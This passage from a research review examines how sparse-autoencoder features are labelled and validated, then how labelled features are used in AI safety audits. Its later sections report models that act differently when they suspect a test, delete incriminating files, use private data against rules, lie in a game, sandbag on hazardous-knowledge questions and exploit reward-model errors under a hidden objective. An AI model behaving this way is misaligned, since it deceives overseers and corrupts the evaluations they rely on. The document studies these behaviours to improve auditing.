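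Choosing features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many listed tokens appeared in each steered text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no such gain. But the output score and the test use the same token list, so one is expected to predict the other. Only an independent test, such as the AxBench benchmark discussed below, can show that output scores also help with concepts that weren't taken from the list.

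### Labels written from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used effects to write the labels themselves. A language model described each feature from one of three kinds of evidence:

- its top-activating texts, as usual
- the tokens that its decoder direction promotes or suppresses most
- the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on random prompts.

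To test a description, they had the model write short texts with the feature amplified, then did the same with each of two random features. They adjusted the strengths so that each feature changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amount. A judge model was given the description and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

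For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions from top-activating texts, 56.5% with descriptions from promoted tokens, and 54.9% with descriptions from amplification. Combining all the evidence raised this to about 66%. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right set, it recognised the set for about 24%, 35%, 32% and 49% of features respectively. Descriptions based on a feature's effects evidently capture those effects better than descriptions based on top-activating texts, but even the best descriptions failed for about half the features.

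The researchers also compared descriptions from top texts with descriptions from promoted tokens for 100 features whose descriptions had passed tests of both inputs and effects. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear connection for 13. For 23, the promoted tokens suggested a broader concept, and for another 23 the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, a connection also found in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based only on the texts or only on the tokens would be misleading.

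That 13% is far lower than the 70.7% that Liu, Li and colleagues reported, but much of the gap probably comes from what was counted as different, since 59 of these 100 pairs of descriptions were not simply similar.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used features' effects to find inputs that activate "dead" features, which had never fired in a large sample of text. Prompts built from the tokens that a feature promotes and suppresses activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features they tried. But most of the successful prompts were just a single token after the marker that opens a text. Such odd inputs show that a feature can fire, but give little evidence about when it would fire in a conversation.

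### Whether one feature has one effect

Labelling a feature by its effect assumes that the effect is similar across contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recording how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed. The changes from each removal form a vector, and a feature with a consistent effect has a high average cosine similarity between these vectors.

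One study examined three SAEs for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, starting with features that help determine which country the model assigns to a city. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects in a single consistent direction. About 19% had effects that varied within a few directions, and most of the others had diffuse effects or fitted none of the categories.

Next they looked at features that are active whenever the model carries out some operation on its prompt, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word that followed it. They made 239 selections across four tasks, selecting some features for more than one task. Only 80 received a classification, and 74 of those had diffuse effects. Even so, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

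Hoang and colleagues attribute this to the task. A feature that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its role can stay the same while the words it promotes change. The same could be true of a feature that makes a model answer falsely, because the false answer could be any word. Its effects would look inconsistent by this measure even if the label "false answers" were accurate, and a single list of promoted words would be useless for naming it. The researchers chose the thresholds for "consistent" themselves, and results from one layer of a small model may not hold in other layers or models.

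### Gradient attribution step by step

The most direct way to choose features by their effects is to ablate each one and see whether the behaviour becomes less likely, but with millions of features this takes too many runs. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), a post from OpenAI, instead estimates the effect of ablating each feature, for all features at once. OpenAI's earlier search for persona features had shortlisted those whose activation changed most during fine-tuning, which may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

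The method starts with a prompt and a completion C that shows the behaviour. Write a for the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, dᵢ for the decoder direction of feature i, and ā for the average activation vector over many prompts. L is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to C. Mean ablation sets the component of a along dᵢ to its average value, and the loss changes by

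ΔL = L(a · dᵢ set to ā · dᵢ) − L(a · dᵢ unchanged)

If ΔL is positive, C has become less likely, so the feature had been helping to produce it.

The next step replaces the ablation with an estimate. The gradient g measures how quickly the loss changes as each entry of a changes, and one backward pass through the model gives it for every entry. The slope of the loss along the feature's direction is g · dᵢ. Ablation moves the activation along that direction from a · dᵢ to ā · dᵢ, so the change in loss is approximately the slope multiplied by this distance:

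δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

This approximation treats the loss as linear. The researchers average δᵢ over the tokens of the prompt, then repeat the calculation for a second completion C′, which the model wrote for the same prompt but without showing the behaviour. They subtract the second result from the first and average the differences over many such pairs.

The table works through three invented features on a one-token prompt.

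| | Activation above average | Slope for C | Slope for C′ | δ for C | δ for C′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Feature C | 0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature A made the bad completion more likely and the good one less likely. A difference of 1.0 means it multiplied the odds of the bad completion over the good one by about 2.7. Feature B was the most active, but it helped both completions equally, as a feature for the prompt's topic might. Feature C would work very well for steering towards the bad completion, but it was at its average level, so it contributed nothing here. B would rank first by activation and C by slope.

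The two completions share a prompt, so the activations on that prompt are identical and only the slopes differ. The method can therefore find features that comparing activations on the prompt could not. But as with other matched pairs, the completions can differ in wording. If the bad ones contain many angry words, features that promote angry words will rank highly whether or not they have anything to do with bad advice.

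### Where the approximation fails

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between a · dᵢ and ā · dᵢ. Suppose the model can give only two answers, and the log-odds of the false one are 6 with a feature active and 0 without it. The feature raises the probability of the false answer from 50% to 99.8%, and ablating it would increase the loss by 0.69. But with the feature active, the slope of the loss against the log-odds is only about −0.0025, so the estimated increase is 0.015.

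Subtracting the paired completion corrects this particular error. The estimate for the true answer is −5.985, and the two estimates differ by 6.0, exactly the change in log-odds. The subtraction works because the log-odds change linearly even when the probabilities don't.

Even when the effect is measured in log-odds, an estimate based on the slope can be far too small if the curve flattens inside the model. Suppose a later component turns a feature's strength s into a contribution to the log-odds of 4 / (1 + e^(−s)), and ablation would lower s from 6 to 0. The contribution would fall from 3.99 to 2, but the slope at 6 is so small that the estimated fall is 0.06. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as one remedy. This method averages the slope along the path between the two values, which requires more computation. The estimate can also fail when either of two features is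 enough to produce a behaviour, because the slope for each can be close to zero while the other is active.

The post also simplifies the SAE by ignoring the encoder and using the component of the activation vector along each decoder direction. As with projection ablation, this can attribute an active feature's effect to an inactive one. A careful researcher would therefore recompute the top features' effects with real ablations, which takes little compute for a list of 100.

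### OpenAI's two case studies

For the first case study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become more broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and kept the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution. For the second, they used a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't, and collected 148 pairs.

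They tested both shortlists by steering, suppressing each feature in the misbehaving model and amplifying it in a separate, well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the results. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both case studies and both directions of steering, the attribution shortlist contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger.

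This is good evidence for choosing features by attribution, because steering is a separate test and both shortlists had 100 entries. It is weaker evidence about any particular feature, because with only 35 pairs the ranking could depend heavily on a few completions. A bootstrap over the pairs would show whether it does.

### The "provocative" feature

The same feature ranked first by attribution in both case studies. When the researchers amplified it in the well-behaved models, it also had a stronger effect than any other shortlisted feature, increasing misalignment by 53% in the first case study and undesirable validation by 40% in the second.

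A person naming this feature would get a different answer from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What it shows | Name it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | Long political arguments about policy, government and ideology | Political commentary |
| Promoted words | "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt", "evil" | Outrage or extremes |
| Steered outputs | Aggressive, inflammatory text, often with violent rhetoric | Provocation |

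OpenAI labelled the feature "provocative". A labeller who saw only the top-activating texts would probably have called it "political argument" and discarded it as irrelevant to health advice. Attribution still identified it, which is a strong reason to measure effects before reading examples.

However, the name doesn't explain much. Inaccurate health information isn't usually provocative, and endorsing a user's mistaken beliefs seems almost the opposite. The steered outputs may also be a poor guide to what the feature does at its ordinary strength. The feature might rank highly for almost any contrast between restrained and emphatic answers. Running attribution on pairs of answers that differ harmlessly, such as plain and enthusiastic restaurant reviews, would test this. If the same feature ranked first again, it would be better to describe it as controlling emphasis than as a common cause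 of two kinds of misconduct.

### The dispute over AxBench

If SAE features have the effects that their labels imply, steering with a feature labelled "baseball" should make a model write about baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on a large scale and found that SAEs did badly. They took 500 feature labels from each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to work the labelled concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean:

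score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scored 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The table shows results for the larger model, including a later attempt by Arad and colleagues to improve the SAE results.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
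| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own rerun of the unfiltered experiment. Their claim of a nearly threefold improvement comes from comparing the filtered features with the scores that Wu and colleagues had published. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment changed the score more than filtering did. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their rerun differed from the published results. Filtering drops the concepts whose features have low output scores, while the scores for the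 other methods cover all the concepts.

A low AxBench score may mean that the dictionary has no direction that produces the concept, or that it has one but the label is attached to another feature. The second explanation is plausible because the labels came from an automatic procedure based on activating texts. The competing trained methods didn't face this risk because they learned from examples of the concept instead of relying on feature labels.

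Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to separate these explanations by replacing the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users of 11 Stack Exchange forums had given their own questions. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired predicted the tag, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They required at least 50 posts per tag and a minimum output score, kept the best 50 matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each match.

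On several forums, steering with these features scored about the same as the LoRA figure from AxBench, but lower than prompting. Random features with their public labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported. The features chosen by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their public labels, so the improvement came from selection as well as from better labels.

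The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, and most concerned common topics that are easy to express in a word or two. Prompting also scored higher on these topics, which suggests that they were easier, whereas the LoRA score came from the original AxBench concepts. However, the judge sometimes gave zero for the concept when a steered text clearly matched its label, so the absolute scores may be too low.

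The labels and the choice of features seem to explain part of AxBench's result, because features from the same family of SAEs could produce much better results. But this doesn't show that most features have clear effects, or that SAEs contain a suitable direction for every concept. A researcher who searches a public website for "deception" and takes the first match is still using the kind of method that AxBench tested.

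Removing the output score from the selection made little difference. Features chosen only because they predicted the tags still steered well. This appears to conflict with the earlier finding that what activates a feature is a poor guide to its effects. One possible explanation is that a feature active throughout a post about baseball represents the post's topic, which also determines which words come next, so the feature's inputs and effects agree. Nobody has a comparable set of user-supplied tags for deception, and there is less reason to expect the same agreement there, because writing about lying is very different from lying to a user.

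In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them separately by how well automatic labels predicted when features fired and by AxBench steering score. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, so in a randomly chosen pair, the SAE with the better labels also steered better about 65% of the time. When they kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero. A good average label score is therefore little help in choosing an SAE for steering. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem within one dictionary. Adding more of the top-ranked features eventually stopped improving steering, because features with weak or negative effects outweighed the useful ones.

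### Settings where the right answer is known

Nobody knows for certain which variables a language model uses, so a failed intervention is hard to interpret. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided this problem by training small models on artificial languages whose grammar they had written. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions, which a model can complete correctly by counting how many expressions it still has to write. An SAE feature fired exactly when that number was one. In a simple version of English, another feature fired only on adjectives.

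These labels would pass almost any test based on inputs, but changing the features had no visible effect on the model's output. In four examples, the model still wrote the required 4, 1, 2 and 8 expressions when the researchers fixed the counter feature at zero, at its maximum or at minus its maximum. Fixing the adjective feature at ten values across its range changed neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences.

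More than 99% of the expressions the model generated were valid, so it must have kept track of the count somehow. Evidently, either the model didn't rely on the SAE feature that reflected the count, or other features carried the same information and made up for the change. When Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss that rewarded predictable effects, they found adjective, verb and adverb features that changed the next word as expected, but the term didn't produce such features for the arithmetic language.

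*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a different reason for failure in its toy-model audit. The toy model compresses 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. A well-trained SAE had a decoder direction close to each of the 22, but for two of them the matching feature never fired when the concept was present, even though the cosine similarity was above 0.999.

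In both cases, the model had stored two concepts on one axis, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for the axis, and because its encoder passes only positive values, the feature fired for one concept and was inactive for the other. If a model stored "honest" and "deceptive" this way, a feature could fire only on honesty. It would be inactive on deceptive text, so a monitor that relied on it would miss the deception, and ablating it would have no effect. Yet subtracting the feature's direction would push the model towards deception. The audit found this combination of no ablation effect and strong, specific steering.

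The failure rate depends heavily on the SAE. For a deliberately poor one, the audit first reported that 17 of 22 matched features never fired. Only about 11% of that SAE's matches passed the usual similarity threshold, so most of the 17 were poor matches, although the abstract describes them as having passed. After retraining under stricter controls, 18 matches passed the threshold, and 3 of those never fired.

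These results show what could go wrong in real language models, but not how often. The artificial languages have few concepts and rigid rules, and Menon and colleagues caution that natural language may bring further complications. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, ablating well-chosen features did far more damage than ablating similar controls, so at least some features that track a variable in a real language model affect its behaviour.

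The toy-model audit also checked 83 concepts in GPT-2. Seven had a close match in a published SAE, and one of those seven features never fired when its concept was present. With so few matches, the true rate of such failures could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The other 76 concepts had no close match, and a handful of features were repeatedly the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. Before steering with the feature nearest to a "deception" direction, a researcher should therefore check whether it is also nearest to directions for unrelated concepts.

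## Labelled features in safety audits of language models

Developers and outside researchers now use labelled features to investigate whether a model is safe. A wrong label can lead them to misidentify the cause of bad behaviour, or to trust good behaviour for the wrong reason. To judge such an audit, a reader needs to know how the researchers picked the features, who labelled them, which controls and alternative labels the researchers tested, and whether amplifying and suppressing a feature had opposite effects.

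### The "toxic persona" feature

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may start to recommend crimes or fantasise about ruling the world. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looked for the cause in copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, fine-tuned on insecure code and on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

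The researchers narrowed a dictionary of 2.1 million features in three steps. They kept the 1,000 whose average activation on 44 test prompts rose most after the bad training. They then steered the original model with each of these at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. Finally, they adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effects. They labelled these ten only after selecting them, so the labels couldn't influence the selection. They chose the labels partly by reading the texts that activated each feature most and partly with the help of o3, another OpenAI model.

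The feature with the strongest effect had only the tenth-largest rise in activation. Steering with it raised the original model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, close to the 56% to 62% produced by fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers in four subjects. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Picking the best of 1,000 features can't explain a rise that large, although it might explain more of the effect of the weakest features on the list, which reached 6%.

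However, steering and fine-tuning produced different kinds of misconduct. On a test of factual accuracy, the models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers in those four subjects scored 84% to 92% for incorrectness, while the steered model scored 0%. Steering with the feature made GPT-4o malicious but did not reproduce the wrong answers that fine-tuning had taught. The feature may explain how the bad conduct spread, but fine-tuning must also have changed something else.

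OpenAI called the feature "toxic persona" because it fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and promotes words such as "killing" and "executions". In chats, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. To check whether it responds to personas in particular, the researchers had a language model sort 15,000 jailbreak prompts by whether they included an instruction to play a transgressive character. The feature's highest activation separated prompts with this instruction from other jailbreaks (ROC-AUC 0.93) and from harmless prompts (ROC-AUC 0.96).

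This is good evidence against the rival name "jailbreaks in general", but it doesn't rule out "toxic language". The sorting rule required the character to be transgressive, and such prompts probably contain more toxic language as well. A better test would compare prompts requesting a harmless character, such as a pirate, with toxic passages that involve no character. The misalignment measure has a similar weakness. The grading instructions were to rate how "evil" each answer was, and the steered answers sounded like a comic-book villain, so a feature for villainous dialogue would score high whether or not it represented a persona.

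The feature's activity also didn't always match the model's misconduct. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. OpenAI suggests using the feature as an early warning, which seems reasonable because larger shares of bad data did produce misalignment. Some models fine-tuned on human-written answers gave misaligned answers even though the feature was not very active. Those models were also incoherent, and the researchers think a different process caused their misalignment. An auditor still couldn't clear a model just because this feature showed little activity.

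The training loss provides the best evidence that training acts through the feature. When the researchers steered the original model with the feature, the loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature therefore helps a model fit wrong answers, which would explain why training on wrong advice strengthened it.

### Features that restore good conduct

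OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after the bad training. Steering with the one that fell most, named "assistant persona", brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. Steering with other features from this group also reduced misalignment but made the answers less coherent.

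The effects were mostly one-sided, since subtracting many of these features from the original model produced little misalignment. The persona features had effects in both directions. OpenAI infers that the persona features drive misalignment and the assistant features protect against it.

Selection could explain some of this difference, since features chosen because they work in one direction will tend to look weaker in the other. It probably can't explain all of it, because the persona features were also chosen for one direction. Redundancy among the features may also contribute, and subtracting several at once would test this.

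The evidence for the label "assistant persona" is weaker than the evidence for the feature's effect. GPT-5 described the feature's top-activating web texts as "instructional explanatory content". OpenAI chose the more psychological name partly because no other feature is as active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply. The feature was also more active when the model answered questions as the assistant than when it answered as a user, but eight other features showed a larger difference. Adding the feature made answers clear and practical, and subtracting it made them whimsical. These findings would also fit the name "neutral explanatory tone", and a neutral tone would remove villainous talk whoever was speaking.

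The rest of the list makes it more plausible that the features distinguish earnest from unserious writing. One of the ten strongest features for restoring good conduct responds to obituaries and other sad news, and others respond to official announcements and formal documents. Many of the features that caused misalignment respond to sarcasm or fiction. The difference in earnestness would account for much of both lists, while it is hard to see why the features of a helpful persona would include one for obituaries.

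*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a test designed to separate persona from style. It also uses matched random controls and extracts the persona from the original model before any misaligned version exists, so the persona can't be tailored to the misaligned model.

### Replications on open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. For each model, they took the 200 features that best matched the change in activations just before the reply, then picked ten by hand using Claude's labels, its ratings of each feature's relevance to misalignment, and steering effects on 32 two-option questions. Unlike in OpenAI's search, the labels influenced which features were selected.

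Ablating the ten features together substantially reduced misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them, and it didn't make the model less coherent. Arditi and Chen don't report ablating ten other features for comparison. They also found that the chosen features became more active after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice, so some of the rise evidently comes from fine-tuning in general. They suggest, with very low confidence, that the original model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression.

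The selection was fairly reliable across training runs. When the fine-tuning was repeated with three random seeds, 145 of the top 200 Llama features appeared every time, including all ten chosen features. In Qwen, five of the ten chosen features appeared every time and nine at least twice.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* extended the work to four open models and provides the best control in this group of studies. The researchers picked 126 of the features that shifted most, choosing those whose machine-written labels suggested a link to misalignment, such as manipulation or sarcasm. Steering with 25 of them (20%) produced misaligned but coherent answers. The most effective feature in Gemma 3 27B, labelled "harmful jailbreak persona", produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. The best features in Llama and Qwen reached 25%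 and 16%, compared with a maximum of about 27% from fine-tuning in both models.

In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of 200. They recorded the highest rate of misaligned answers each feature produced at any steering strength that kept incoherence within 10%.

| | Hand-picked features, average best rate | Random features, average best rate |
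|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Both the hand-picked and the random features had shifted strongly after the bad training, so the groups differed mainly in that a person had chosen one of them by reading the labels. The comparison is therefore a rare direct test of whether labels predict effects, and they clearly did. The researchers tried extra strengths for promising features, which gave the hand-picked group a small advantage. But each rate came from 240 answers, and the random features averaged less than one misaligned answer each, so a few more attempts would hardly have closed the gap.

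Still, 80% of the features picked did not induce misalignment, so the labels were wrong, or at least unhelpful, about most of them. A feature's rank by activation shift didn't predict its steering effect either. Some of the Llama and Qwen features also appeared in Arditi and Chen's work, but both studies used the same SAEs for those models, so the overlap doesn't show that a different SAE would contain these features.

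The features that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen didn't reliably remove it when subtracted, although subtracting a Gemma 2 feature labelled "megalomaniacal declarations" cut it to about 1%. Adding features that the bad training had suppressed was also effective at reducing misalignment. One of these, labelled "polite uncertainty markers", cut Gemma 2's misalignment rate after medical training from 27.5% to 1.25%. Random features were tested only for causing misalignment, so it is unclear how often an arbitrary feature would also have reduced it.

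The researchers also fine-tuned the models on web documents that strongly activated particular features. This raised the activation of 21 of the 23 features tested, but the models didn't become coherently misaligned and often produced text resembling web pages instead of answering. Fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same kinds of documents did produce misalignment, at rates of up to about 10%. As with GPT-4o, a rise in a labelled feature's activation was not enough to predict the behaviour the feature is named after.

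### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in many safety tests, but it often wrote that it was probably being tested. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, Anthropic investigated whether treating the situations as tests partly explained the good behaviour. If so, the model might behave worse in situations it treated as real.

The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one, and looked for the features whose activation on misalignment tests had risen most. They focused on four, which they named by hand: "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The lists they chose from also included features for JSON field names, JavaScript code and fragments of words. They used ad hoc methods to find six more features, with labels such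 as "living in a simulation or dream". They also built four directions without the sparse autoencoder, by subtracting the activations on one short prompt from those on a contrasting one. One pair of prompts was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Many of the tests were honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught. On one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests. But Sonnet 4.5 had trained on very similar scenarios, so the features may have become more active partly because the model had learned to recognise that kind of text.

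Anthropic then subtracted each of the 14 directions at every token on 100 honeypot prompts. Without steering, the model mentioned a possible test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Subtracting any of the directions made it mention tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led it to take misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence. The rate of these actions reached 8% or 9% of prompts at most, and for most directions it was either zero or between 1% and 5%.

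Ten random SAE features of the same length reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions in about 1,000 trials. Eight or nine misaligned actions in 100 trials is therefore very unlikely to be chance, even after testing 14 directions, but one in 100 would be much weaker evidence. The random features are a fair control only for the ten labelled features, because the four contrast directions varied in length. One of those four produced the system card's detailed example of the model deleting incriminating files.

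A stricter control would use features that became more active during training but are unrelated to tests, such as the one for JSON field names. Like the chosen features, these are active on the honeypots, whereas a random feature may have little to do with such text. If subtracting them also led to misaligned actions, the label "evaluation awareness" would lose much of its support.

The 8% or 9% figure is the highest rate among 14 edits on one set of prompts, so it does not measure Sonnet 4.5's real rate of misconduct. On another test, which gave the model opportunities to sabotage research, the edits led to misaligned actions on one or a few of 50 prompts. On a test about financial crimes, they led to none. In every case, the rate stayed below that of the earlier model Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage prompts.

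The researchers also ran longer automated audits, in which another model set up scenarios and judged the results. Subtracting the "fake or suspicious content" feature increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range for random features. In one scenario, the audited model trained a system on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules.

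Anthropic considered whether its directions mixed awareness of tests with good conduct itself, but thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts and the features' example texts didn't refer to ethics. The "fake or suspicious content" feature raises a more specific concern, because it promotes the words "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake". Many honeypots invite the model to falsify records or hide misconduct. Suppressing a feature that helps the model detect fraud could make it more likely to comply, whether or not it had identified the scenario as a possible test. A researcher could check this by subtracting the feature while the model looks for fraud in ordinary accounts. If the model missed more fraud, the label "evaluation awareness" would be too narrow for this feature.

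The system card also reports a test of whether the features affected behaviour without steering. The researchers used the early version of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often, to generate ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of the four main features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with the features having a small effect on behaviour, but it could also reflect differences between the prompts, since some may have been both less artificial and more tempting.

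Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. Suppressing features and contrast directions again reduced the model's remarks about tests, but had little effect on misalignment. Anthropic had not trained Opus 4.5 on prompts that resembled honeypots, so the model may have depended less on suspicion of a test as a cue to behave well. The edits may also have mostly stopped the model from talking about tests, leaving unspoken suspicion in place.

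An independent method could help check whether a model suspects a test without saying so. In a natural-language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation vector into a written description, and another rebuilds the vector from that description. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, though it hadn't said so. Such descriptions can be fluent and still wrong, but if an SAE feature labelled as suspicion of a test is active where they mention one, the label has some support beyond its top-activating examples.

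### Features labelled "deception"

The Secret Agenda experiments tested feature labels written by a language model. Researchers placed 38 models in a game where lying helped a player win, and models from every family lied. In the open models with available SAEs, features labelled "deception" were rarely active during the lies. Steering with more than 100 deception-related features, including many in the larger Llama models, did not prevent lying.

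Labels based on passages *about* deception would explain why the features stayed inactive, but so could absorption. The failed steering is harder to interpret, because other features may have compensated for the change, or the model may represent deception in a layer without a suitable SAE.

In a separate test about insider trading, the researchers ignored the labels and found that overall patterns of SAE activations could separate deceptive from compliant responses. The differences the SAEs captured may have been only in wording or subject. The researchers describe all of these findings as preliminary.

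The results are strong evidence against searching a list of machine-written labels for "deception" and trusting the matches, but they are less relevant to features chosen by their effects. When OpenAI compared GPT-4o before and after training it to cheat on coding tasks, it found a feature that fired on conversations in which one character deceives another. Of the features OpenAI steered, this one was the second most effective at making the model falsely claim to have used a tool. The label was informative in this case, although another feature had a stronger effect on the behaviour it named.

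### Deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging if it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then tried to restore its accuracy by steering with 15 machine-labelled features from a public SAE. Five labels concerned sandbagging, deception or tests, five concerned truthfulness or expertise, and five were unrelated.

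They measured the share of the lost accuracy that steering recovered:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%)

The best feature recovered 25%, and the features related to sandbagging, deception and tests were among the most effective. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 21.8%, and one labelled as emphasising accuracy and truthfulness had no significant effect. Nguyen and colleagues call the results ambiguous, because steering may only have added noise.

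Noise looks like the better explanation. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%, well above the sandbagging model's 15.6%. If steering confused the model into guessing, its recovery would be (25 − 15.6) / 43, or 21.9%, which is almost exactly the emoticon feature's result. The best feature's recovery of 25% corresponds to an accuracy of 26.4%, only about one standard error above guessing.

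The researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at which questions the steered model answered correctly. If steering had stopped the sandbagging, the correct answers would be concentrated among the questions the model gets right when it isn't sandbagging. If steering had only made the model guess, it would be right about a quarter of the time regardless of the question. Testing more control features would also help, because the five unrelated ones revealed a problem but were too few to measure it well.

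Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was deployed and not in an evaluation worked much better, recovering 83% of the lost accuracy. This shows that the knowledge was easy to recover in this experiment and that the labelled features did so poorly. The same sentence might fail on a model that was sandbagging on its own initiative and had reason to distrust the prompt.

### Audits with a planted answer

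In most audits, nobody knows the cause of a model's behaviour, so a plausible but wrong explanation can go undetected. Anthropic researchers avoided this problem in 2025 by training a model with a hidden objective and asking others to find it. They first taught the model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, which showed that it had learned a general objective.

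Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three found the objective, using SAE features, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

This is stronger evidence than the other audits provide, because everyone could see if a team was wrong. A team that found a "deception" feature and built a convincing explanation around it would still have failed if it named the wrong objective. The organisers had also confirmed the objective from the model's behaviour, so the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a feature.

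However, the game tests a whole investigation, so it doesn't isolate what SAEs added. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, while the unsuccessful one had neither. Comparing teams that differed only in their access to an SAE would measure its contribution, but would require many more than four teams. The concealment study used a model with a similar planted objective, but there was no known answer for which features take part in hiding it.

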